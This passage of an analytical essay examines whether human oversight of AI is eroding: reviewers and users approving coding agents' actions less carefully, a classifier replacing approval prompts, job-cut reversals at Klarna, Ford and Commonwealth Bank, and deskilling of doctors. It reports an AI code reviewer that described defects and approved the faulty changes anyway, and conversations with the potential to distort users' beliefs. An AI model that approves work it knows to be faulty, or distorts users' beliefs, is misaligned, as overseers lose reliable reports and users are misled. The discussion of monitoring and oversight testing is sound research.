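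That inference is weak, because people comment when they find something wrong. If the agents wrote better code, a reviewer who read every line would approve more of it and comment less. The comparison with human-written code is evidence against reviewers becoming more lenient in general, but it doesn't rule out better agents, which would also raise approval only for agents' work. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of how the quality of the agents' code changed.

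Other results are some evidence that better agents don't explain the whole change. An update would improve an agent for all its reviewers at once, yet a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Devin and Codex (8.7 to 9.8 points). But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. The study shows convincingly that people approved more and wrote less, but it can't show that they overlooked more mistakes.

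### From approving each step to interrupting

Agents also run commands while they work, and some commands can delete data or expose passwords without leaving any trace in the finished code. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

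Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise Claude, from approving each action, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean that someone was checking. In 32% of interruptions, users were correcting Claude or supplying missing technical context. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. Experienced people may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

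The most experienced users were also unusual. Anthropic published the comparison on 18 February 2026 and included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These people may have wanted more automation from the start. Some of the change may also come from users gradually finding a setting that suited them, since everyone had to start with manual approval.

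Businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models seem to supervise complex work less closely than simple work. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks aren't necessarily the dangerous ones, however, and only 0.8% of all the actions appeared to be irreversible.

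### A default that removes the prompt

Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans would by default use a classifier instead of asking users to approve each action. The classifier is an automated check that allows routine actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. In October the company said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. Users can still switch back to manual approval, and administrators can turn the automatic mode off.

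Anthropic argued that the old prompts had become a formality. Users approved 97% of them, which is weak evidence on its own because most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed, and nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval.

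The company also tested directly whether people would catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm.

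Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had seen 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did no worse in longer sessions. People caught six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic built the classifier, published the comparison that favours it, and has a commercial interest in the results. An agent that rarely stops to ask is more useful, and Anthropic advertises in the same announcement that business customers who use the automatic mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The testers had no code of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than developers at work, although knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic also does not report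 how many testers met the dangerous command late in a session, so the precision of the 5% figure is unclear.

The result still matters despite these reservations, because developers at work would approve more than half of the dangerous commands even if they were three times as careful as the testers. People had the authority to say no at the prompt, but most did not use it when they should have.

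Kulveit and colleagues expect human oversight to disappear through steps like this one, in which a company sees that people are slowing the work and has a good reason to remove them. But replacing a poor check with a better one is also a normal part of adopting a technology. This step counts as normal adoption only if people are still checking something more important than individual commands.

### Neglect, trust and checking at a higher level

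People may check less because they have stopped paying attention, because the AI has become more reliable, because they now examine plans and results instead of each step, or for all three reasons at once.

The evidence for neglect is strongest for approval prompts, and some of it comes from outside Anthropic. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers who read code carefully may therefore still pay little attention to what an agent does while writing it.

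Higher stakes did not seem to make developers more careful. In the survey, the 65 developers working on systems that could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed reported approving six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. This is modest evidence against the ordinary diffusion account, which predicts that people will keep checking work where errors are serious. The evidence is limited because the sample was small and not random, the developers described their own habits, and a person working on a medical system may use an agent only for its harmless parts.

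Anthropic's records of its own staff offer some evidence that their trust in Claude Code was justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This evidence is more useful than most because it shows that results improved as intervention fell. However, Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and staff would also have intervened less if they had overlooked errors. Checking less can be sensible when a tool makes fewer errors, so the capability confound applies to oversight as well as to adoption.

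Some developers have shifted their attention away from line-by-line review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that such review could not keep up with agents, and 57% said they watched agents' output and intervened when necessary. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of its respondents had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% had used it to decide which changes deserved attention. Between 13% and 23% had let AI post review comments on its own. Most of these reviewers still read code, but AI influenced where they looked.

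In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) thinks this is only a halfway stage. He argues that human review of AI-written code is already a rubber stamp, because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. He would have one agent check another's work and reserve human review for high-risk changes, new architecture and code that regulators require a named person to answer for. His paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and he acknowledges the serious objection that an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code.

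Automated reviewers can also find a fault and approve the work anyway. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model accepted 28 faulty changes in one configuration, and its reviews described the defect in 16 of them. The model may have treated those defects as outside the task's requirements. A manager who read only the final verdicts would have missed all 16.

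People who supervise AI agents need to know something about what the agents did. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely" looked at raw code any more and that researchers increasingly depended on models "even to perceive the world". A supervisor who reads a summary written by the system she supervises may be approving the work mainly on the basis of the system's own description.

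Bodkin and colleagues suggest testing for this with a kind of oral examination. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain its design, code and findings without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the research. The examination would show whether the supervisors understood the work they had approved, but not whether they would have stopped it if something had been wrong.

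The evidence up to 2026 differs by type of check. People seem to neglect individual approval prompts, and they review pull requests less thoroughly because there are too many of them. They do push back on plans, but we can't tell from a 39% rejection rate whether they reject the bad ones, because developers also turn down plans when they have changed their minds or want a different style. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether people are as good at catching dangerous plans as they are at catching dangerous commands.

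### How planted errors could decide between them

Researchers could distinguish between the three explanations by planting errors in plans as well as routine steps, varying the stakes, and recording how often the AI made serious mistakes of its own.

| Explanation | AI's own serious errors | Planted errors in routine steps | Planted errors in plans and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | As common as before | People miss them even when much is at stake | People miss these too |
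| Justified trust | Rarer than before | People miss cheap ones but catch expensive ones | People catch expensive ones |
| Higher-level checking | May or may not have changed | People miss many, but a later check stops them | People catch most |

The stakes matter because skipping a check is sometimes sensible. Suppose checking an invoice costs the wholesaler £1 of its clerk's time, and its AI agent lets through one forgery in every 5,000 invoices. If a forgery costs £2,000 on average, each check saves at most 40p, and the clerk is right to skip it. If the agent starts handling £50,000 payments with the same error rate, each check could save up to £10, so she should make it. A clerk whose trust in the agent is justified should therefore catch a larger share of the forgeries among large payments than among small ones. If she misses the same share of both, she is probably neglecting the work.

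The test also needs correct items, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) offers a good design, although it tested automated checks instead of people. It used 65 planted defects and 69 clean changes. The AI models that served as final reviewer caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the clean changes. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most clean changes, so scoring only the defects would have overrated them.

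Researchers should also record separately whether a person noticed an error and whether she rejected it, since someone without the authority to reject an error may notice it and still let it through. Recording both would have revealed more about Anthropic's testers, some of whom may have recognised the danger but assumed that nothing in an artificial environment could matter.

A convincing test needs a fair number of errors. Suppose researchers want to know whether a catch rate has fallen from p₁ to p₂, and p̄ is the average of the two. The number of planted errors needed in each condition is roughly:

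n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power). For a fall from 17% to 5%, as in Anthropic's study, n is about 105, so researchers would need about 105 errors from early in people's sessions and another 105 from late in them. A smaller fall, from 17% to 12%, would require nearly 780 of each.

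These errors must also be rare, or people will start looking for them. If the wholesaler planted one forgery among every 500 invoices, it would need 52,500 invoices to plant 105. A clerk who approves 400 a morning would need about 131 mornings, which is more than six months of work for one condition. A large employer could spread the test across many clerks, but a small one could learn only whether its checking was very good or very bad.

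The formula also assumes that each error is an independent trial. Showing ten errors to one reviewer provides less information than showing one error to each of ten reviewers. If each person saw ten errors and the correlation between each person's results was 0.1, the required sample size would rise by a factor of 1.9 (1 + 9 × 0.1), to about 200 per condition. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a planted-defect result in AI code review that disappeared once the analysis accounted for this kind of clustering. The experiment had only eight cases, and at least six would have had to differ in the same direction to give a significant result. Anthropic avoided the problem by showing each tester a single dangerous command.

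### Work that leaves no review log

Law firms, consultancies and management teams do not seem to have published anything comparable to these software records. When a lawyer reads an AI-drafted contract and changes nothing, the file looks the same as if she had not read it. When a manager accepts an AI system's recommendation, the record shows her decision but usually not what else she considered.

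The software findings may not apply to other fields. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, whereas checking a legal opinion may take as much expertise as writing one. Anthropic suggests that this could make trust in AI grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance. It might equally lead people to approve work they can't check quickly. There was also little agent activity outside software to study in early 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, programming made up nearly half of agents' actions on Anthropic's public API, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

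The evidence about professional work concerns results and attitudes more than checking. In a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, knowledge workers did worse with AI than without it on tasks beyond its abilities. They may have accepted wrong answers, but they could also have wasted time on a poor tool. Wu and colleagues cite another study in which knowledge workers who were more confident in generative AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. As with code review, lower effort is harmless if the confidence is justified.

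Professional liability could make lawyers more careful than programmers. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly. A lawyer who signs a court filing is personally responsible for it, while a volunteer who approves a change to open-source code usually is not. Researchers could test this in a law firm by planting errors, such as false citations, in practice briefs used only inside the firm.

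The best available clue to whether managers still check work is how many people they supervise. MIT FutureTech's *The megamanager era* (2026) reports that the average American manager now oversees 12 people, and presents AI as both a cause of the increase and a justification for it. A manager with more people to supervise has less time to check what each of them has accepted from an AI system. But the figure does not show whether managers checked this work before their teams grew, and companies also remove layers of management simply to save money.

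*Who's in Charge?* has far more data on how people defer to AI, though most of it concerns private life. Its researchers, who include Kulveit's co-authors Douglas and Duvenaud, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for the potential to distort a person's beliefs or value judgements, or to lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem was a potential for distorted beliefs, which occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones.

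Some users asked for complete romantic messages and instructions on when to send them, and appeared to use the messages word for word. A few later regretted it and said the messages did not sound like them. This is delegation without meaningful checking, but a person writing to a partner has no reviewer, employer or written procedure, so these cases are weak evidence of how often lawyers or managers do the same.

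The study also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The trend comes from conversations that users chose to send feedback on, so a change in who sent feedback could explain the rise. Users also rated the moderate and severe cases more positively than average. If office workers react similarly, an employer that judges an AI system by staff satisfaction could rate it highly exactly where people have stopped questioning it.

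## What companies that reversed their AI job cuts show

An employer whose staff no longer check an AI system's work may still find out about its mistakes from angry customers or faulty products. Several well-known employers have looked for people to do work they had expected AI to handle, a pattern journalists call the "AI boomerang". In the three best-documented cases, none of the companies appears to have stopped using the AI, so the pattern may not be direct evidence that companies can undo delegation.

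### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, stopped hiring for over a year while it built up its AI systems. In early 2024 it launched a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a promotional case study, reports that in its first month the assistant handled two-thirds of Klarna's service chats and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna outsources customer service work, as Fortune (2024) noted, so some of the saving probably came from buying less labour from contractors rather than from dismissing employees.

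About fifteen months after the launch, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. According to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carried the interview, Klarna was testing a new group of remote workers, two of whom had started. It hoped they would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" it still outsourced. The promise may have moved some conversations from the chatbot to people, but the recruitment plan was mainly to replace outsourced agents with other human workers.

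Less than two weeks later, Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks, March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. By the third quarter of 2025, he was telling investors that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. But CX Dive pointed out that customer service and operations cost $50 million that quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Bringing people back could explain the increase, but Klarna also had 32% more active users, so the cost per user fell by about 10%.

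Klarna's total workforce did not recover either. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski expected it to fall from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year, because around 20% of staff leave annually. In February 2026 he still put the workforce at 3,000 and expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). With 20% attrition and no hiring, it would fall below 2,000 in two years, so Klarna could hire many people and still shrink that much by 2030. Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) found over two dozen open positions at the company in September 2025, which is consistent with a shrinking workforce.

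City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter* reported that by early 2026 Klarna employed half as many people as in 2022. Klarna attributes the decline to AI, but it measures the decline from more than a year before its AI assistant existed. By 2022 investors had cut the company's valuation from $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion, which alone gave it reason to save money.

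Accounts also conflict on whether Klarna's service got worse. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had laid off representatives with institutional knowledge. Klarna reported no drop in customer satisfaction. Both accounts could be right if the assistant handled simple questions well enough to keep average satisfaction from falling despite its failures on difficult ones.

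### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford's change took longer. In June 2026 its executives told reporters that the carmaker had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years to help fix its quality problems. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had been relying "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted, according to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. It is unclear when that reliance began, so people outside Ford can't tell how long it lasted.

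As experienced engineers left Ford, they took much of their knowledge of recurring faults with them. Jacobs reports in *Ford learned the hard way that AI can't replace experienced engineers* that this knowledge, often undocumented, never reached the data used to train Ford's AI. Losing the engineers therefore made the AI worse at the work and left Ford less able to rely on people instead.

In its account of the quality gains, Ford (2026) put the number of veteran specialists at roughly 300. Ford's statement, which Motor1 published, said it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent". Some were former employees and others came from suppliers. Some coverage, including IBTimes UK's *AI Backfires at Ford*, claimed that Ford had sacked hundreds of engineers in favour of AI and then brought them back. Ford has not said that it dismissed all of the specialists, or that AI was the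 reason any of them left.

These engineers have no daily production targets. They run mandatory weekly design reviews, look for faults before a design reaches the factory, teach younger staff and reprogram the AI tools. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* that an AI vision system still checks hoses and electrical connections at 33 plants, using more than 1,000 cameras. Ford has also added over 100,000 AI-driven software tests. It seems to have increased both human oversight and automation, which counts against the prediction that checking declines. The ordinary diffusion account predicts careful checking in carmaking, because companies like Ford pay for their own defects.

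Those defects were expensive enough to justify almost any rehiring bill, so Ford's decision doesn't show that reversal was cheap. Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. If each of the 350 engineers cost $250,000 a year (an invented figure), together they would cost $87.5 million, and preventing about 2% of the recall costs would cover that.

In a year, Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a J.D. Power survey of problems in the first three months of ownership. The veterans don't account for all of this improvement, because Ford had also reorganised its engineering and manufacturing, replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders there and improved its software. The biggest gain was in infotainment. Ford still recalls more vehicles than any other carmaker in America.

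### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed AI job cuts within a few weeks. In July 2025 the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reported that 45 of them were customer service jobs that the bank planned to replace with an AI voice bot. The bot sorts incoming calls, and the bank expected it to reduce them by 2,000 a week, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025).

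Calls increased instead. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* described managers offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. On 21 August the bank said it had been wrong to consider the 45 roles unnecessary. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) reported that staff could keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave. The bank does not appear to have withdrawn the bot, and it did not restore the other 45 roles.

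The original decision looks doubtful even if the bank's forecast was right. A drop of 2,000 calls a week is about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 people, which is unlikely to be a full-time job. The bank may have counted other savings too, but it could have misjudged its staffing needs as well as the technology.

The bank could easily reverse this decision because it still had the employees and their knowledge. It paid overtime and apologized publicly, and the staff spent weeks expecting to lose their jobs. The case supports Jedlička's argument that workers resist, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that existing institutions correct mistakes. But the union had leverage partly because the bank could not answer its phones without union members. Timing matters to Kulveit and colleagues' argument because it concerns what happens once an employer can operate without those workers.

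### Rehiring without ending delegation

Ford brought people in but kept its AI, so its reversal was partial at most. Klarna may not have reversed even partially, since its AI assistant went on to do more work. Commonwealth Bank cancelled a staff cut before most of the effects had occurred.

News reports usually count jobs, which can hide how much work is still delegated to AI. Measuring whether delegation has receded requires counting the work as well as the people. Suppose a call centre has 100 agents answering 9,000 queries a week. The company introduces a chatbot that answers 6,000 of them and dismisses 60 agents. The remaining 40 struggle because the queries left to them are the difficult ones, so the company rehires 20. Its human staff has grown by half, but the chatbot still answers two-thirds of the queries.

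Ingka Group, which runs most of the world's Ikea stores, introduced a chatbot that handles about 47% of customer enquiries. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*, it chose not to eliminate around 8,500 jobs and retrained many of the employees as interior design advisers, so it had no job cuts to reverse and kept people who knew its customers.

Whether rehiring reduces delegation to AI also depends on what the returning staff do. Some may take over tasks from the AI, which reduces delegation. Others may answer questions the AI can't or check its output, which can make it easier to delegate more. In a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half, 38% of the hiring managers who reported rehiring said their organisation had needed more human oversight or quality control than it expected. Such jobs fit Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that more people will control AI for a living, but they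 don't show that the organisations gave AI less to do.

### A percentage of what?

It is "hard to know" how often companies rehire after cutting jobs for AI, according to the Associated Press. Many published percentages come from firms that sell staffing services or workforce software. Orgvue makes workforce planning software, Careerminds helps dismissed workers find jobs and SHL develops employment tests. People Matters reported the Orgvue and SHL findings, and IBTimes UK reported those from Careerminds. Jacobs's *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees as AI falls short* describes an analysis by another firm, Visier, which used employment records instead of asking for opinions.

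| Firm | Whose answers or records | Result | A percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgvue | Organisations that had dismissed workers because of AI | 32% had to rehire | Those organisations |
| Robert Half | 2,000 US hiring managers | 29% or 32% reported refilling a role | Apparently all the managers |
| Careerminds | 600 human resources leaders involved in AI-related layoffs | 68% refilled at least a quarter of the roles | Companies that had made such layoffs |
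| SHL | Over 1,000 US workers | Nearly 20% had lost work to AI and been asked back | All the US workers |
| Visier | 2.4 million workers at 142 companies | 5.3% returned to their former employer | Everyone those companies laid off, for any reason |

Both Robert Half figures come from accounts of a Fast Company article. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* gives 32% of the managers, while TechSpot gives about 29% of companies and 32% for the technology sector alone. The sector figure may explain the difference. The question covered organisations that had cut a role or an employee mainly because AI had raised productivity, then rehired for exactly the same role.

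Either figure is hard to reconcile with Orgvue's. If 32% of all organisations had cut jobs for AI and rehired, and only 32% of those that cut jobs had rehired, then every organisation must have cut jobs for AI. But Gartner found that only 20% of 321 customer service leaders had reduced headcount because of AI. The samples differ, but another likely reason for the mismatch is that Robert Half counted managers rather than employers, so ten managers at one large company could all report the same rehiring.

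Careerminds asked about companies much like those in Orgvue's survey and found a rate twice as high. About a third of its respondents had refilled between 25% and 50% of the roles they eliminated, and slightly more than a third had refilled over half. Even if the rest refilled none, the average across all respondents would be at least 26%. This is well above Visier's 5.3%, but a company can refill a role without rehiring the person who held it.

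The SHL result is implausible as a national estimate. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so nearly one in five would be about 30 million people who had lost work to AI and then heard from their old employer. TechSpot reports that employers and others have blamed generative AI for hundreds of thousands of layoffs over the past year. Respondents may have interpreted the question loosely, or people with this experience may have been more likely to take the survey.

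Visier's figure is the most reliable of the five because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or opinion of AI. It had been steady for several years and had recently begun to rise. But it includes layoffs unrelated to AI and leaves out jobs that went to new hires or contractors, so it could overstate or understate AI reversals.

The same events can produce very different percentages. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 200 cut 50 jobs each because of AI. Later, 64 of those firms each refill 15 of the jobs they cut, and half of the refilled jobs go to the people who held them before.

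| What the percentage describes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that cut jobs for AI and later rehired | 64 ÷ 200 | 32% |
| All firms that cut jobs for AI and later rehired | 64 ÷ 1,000 | 6.4% |
| Eliminated jobs that firms refilled | 960 ÷ 10,000 | 9.6% |
| Dismissed workers who returned | 480 ÷ 10,000 | 4.8% |

A third of these firms had to rehire, but over 95% of the dismissed workers never came back. Neither figure measures how much work the AI was still doing.

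In February 2026 Gartner predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had cut customer service jobs because of AI would refill them under different job titles. That period has not ended, so the prediction cannot yet be confirmed. If Gartner's 20% figure for headcount reductions applied to all customer service departments, the prediction would mean rehiring in one department in ten. The new titles would also make the prediction hard to check, since a survey question about "the exact same role" might not count them.

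### What it takes to get people back

Returning workers may want better terms than they had before. In the SHL survey, nearly half of US workers said they would need a significant pay rise to go back to a former employer after a layoff, and 43% would want a written guarantee of job security. Only 6.6% would refuse to return under any circumstances, though Lucy Beaumont, a senior vice-president at SHL, told the Associated Press that many people do not want to return to a company that laid them off. The survey covers what people say they would ask for, and employers may end up paying less.

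A lasting pay rise can do more than a large one-time expense to keep an AI system in place. The insurer described earlier would give up its AI only if the system cost more than $1.05 million a year. If its claims team, which cost $1 million a year, wanted 20% more pay to return, that threshold would rise to $1.25 million. At the insurer's 10% cost of capital, the one-time cost of restoring the team would have to rise by $2 million to have the same effect.

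This would be a ratchet only if the extra pay grew the longer a company delegated work to AI. If the premium is for scarce skill, it could keep rising as experienced people retire or change careers, but if it is for broken trust, it might not grow over time. None of the surveys compares pay by how long the employer had used AI.

In an often quoted estimate, Orgvue found that companies spend about $1.27 for every dollar they save through layoffs. According to Jacobs, that includes severance, unemployment insurance and other indirect expenses. The figure covers layoffs in general and doesn't measure the cost of reversing them. A company has already spent much of this money by the time it considers rehiring, and what it has already spent should not affect whether it rehires.

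Employers that reverse cuts also don't have to restore the same workforce. In late 2025 Forrester predicted that companies would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they attributed to AI, but that most would hire cheaper workers abroad. People would then do the work again, but they wouldn't be the ones who knew the organisation. TechSpot adds that firms may take back experienced staff but still not hire for entry-level jobs, which would recover today's expertise without training anyone to replace it.

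Ford avoided some of this by pairing its veterans with junior engineers. It could also recruit from suppliers, whose staff already understood how its vehicles are made. Smaller employers may have no similar source of experienced staff, and Ford would have fewer people to recruit if its suppliers stopped training engineers.

### How much the reversals prove

The three cases count against the claim that delegating work to AI has already become irreversible. Employers could still find people to hire, and at least one company got better results after doing so. Ford was able to rebuild its design reviews after adopting AI. Customers and courts could still reject what the AI produced.

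Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI that does the work better than people, and they never claimed that this would happen so quickly. Ford and Commonwealth Bank changed course because their systems fell short. Gradual disempowerment and ordinary diffusion both predict that companies will react to expensive failures. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of seeing a few such reversals by 2026 was 80% under gradual disempowerment and 95% under ordinary diffusion. The likelihood ratio would be 0.84, which would lower a reader's probability for gradual disempowerment from 50% to about 46%. It would be much stronger evidence against gradual disempowerment if a company took work back from an AI system that was performing well and saving money.

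Some reversals may not concern AI. Kathy Ross, an analyst at Gartner, said that wider economic conditions, not just automation, had influenced most of the recent job cuts in customer service. If an employer blames AI for a cut it made because sales were weak, and hires again when sales improve, it has reversed a layoff without having delegated the work to AI.

The published cases are also a poor sample. Reporters notice when a famous company boasts about AI and then reverses its cuts, but not when an accounts office quietly rehires two clerks. Beaumont said companies don't always publicise their reversals, partly because shareholders may have liked the original cuts. A union had an interest in publicising Commonwealth Bank's reversal. Ford discussed its veterans while celebrating a quality award, and Leggett wondered how far Klarna had shaped its account of AI savings to suit its stock market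 listing.

These omissions make reversals look rarer than they are. But coverage of embarrassing failures also makes AI look less successful than it is, because reporters have no second story to write when a system works and permanently replaces people. A company that wants its old staff back but can't find or afford them has no reversal to announce either. It would appear in the records as a satisfied user of AI, even though its inability to rehire would be evidence of a ratchet.

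## Whether skills and institutional knowledge are being lost

An employer that wants to take work back from AI needs people who can do it. Suppose the wholesaler asks its clerk to match invoices by hand again. She may have done this for years but lost the skill while the agent did the work, or she may have joined after the agent arrived and never learned. Or she may match invoices well but not know that one supplier always bills twice in December, because the colleague who knew has retired and nobody wrote it down.

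Practice may restore a skill that has faded, but someone who never had the skill needs to be taught it, and a firm may have to rediscover what a retired employee knew. Some losses matter only if the AI becomes unavailable, such as a clerk forgetting the keyboard shortcuts for manual entry. Forgetting what a forged invoice looks like matters even while the AI is in use, because the clerk is supposed to catch its mistakes.

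### Doctors working without their software

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths called polyps in the bowel. Some polyps are adenomas, which can become cancerous, so hospitals track the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma. Detection software marks possible polyps on the screen as the doctor works.

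*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 of these examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true drop could be small. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

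Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so a change in the patients, the season or a wider trend could explain part of the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, likewise warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose an ability. They were still using the software in other examinations, and may have got used to waiting for it to point things out.

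Letters to the journal offered two interpretations. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cited an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the bowel wall when they used AI, and thought doctors might be looking for the software's marks instead of polyps. In another letter, under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors had moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about a growth. They considered this harmless as long as hospitals preserve doctors' ability to work when the software is absent or wrong, and recommended regular practice with it switched off. Detection rates alone can't show whether the Polish doctors had improved at anything else.

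In their published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as a way to generate hypotheses rather than a definitive result. They also repeated a warning about trials of the software. If doctors in a trial's comparison group have already used AI elsewhere, their unaided work may have got worse, which would make the software look better than it is. Suppose doctors originally find adenomas in 28% of examinations without the software and 30% with it. If using the software cuts their unaided rate to 22%, a later trial will show a benefit of eight percentage points instead of two. A hospital that relied on this trial would have a stronger reason to keep the software because its doctors had got worse without it. If the loss lasted, it would be slightly harder for the hospital to stop using the software.

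### After the software was gone

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing whether the effect lasts. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used detection software, while they used it and after they stopped using it. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

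| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was detectably better or worse after the removal than before it. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but the three with the lowest detection rates at the start did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Adjusting for differences between individual doctors removed nearly all of the gain.

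Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. The results of the two studies, both of which Yuichi Mori worked on, are compatible, since the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But the Norwegian trial did not measure unaided performance during the AI phase, so it can't show that the doctors had lost any skill to recover. The software also made no detectable difference to the experienced doctors while they had it, which may mean that they never relied on it.

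The trial could have missed a brief dip. If a doctor's detection rate fell six points on the day the software was removed, then recovered steadily over four weeks, the average shortfall over six months would be only about half a point. The trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss either. For experienced doctors, its confidence interval extends to a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop.

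Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which unaided detection rates did not decline after the software was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding polyps improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring. But doctors may improve over three years simply by doing more colonoscopies, which could hide a loss of skill.

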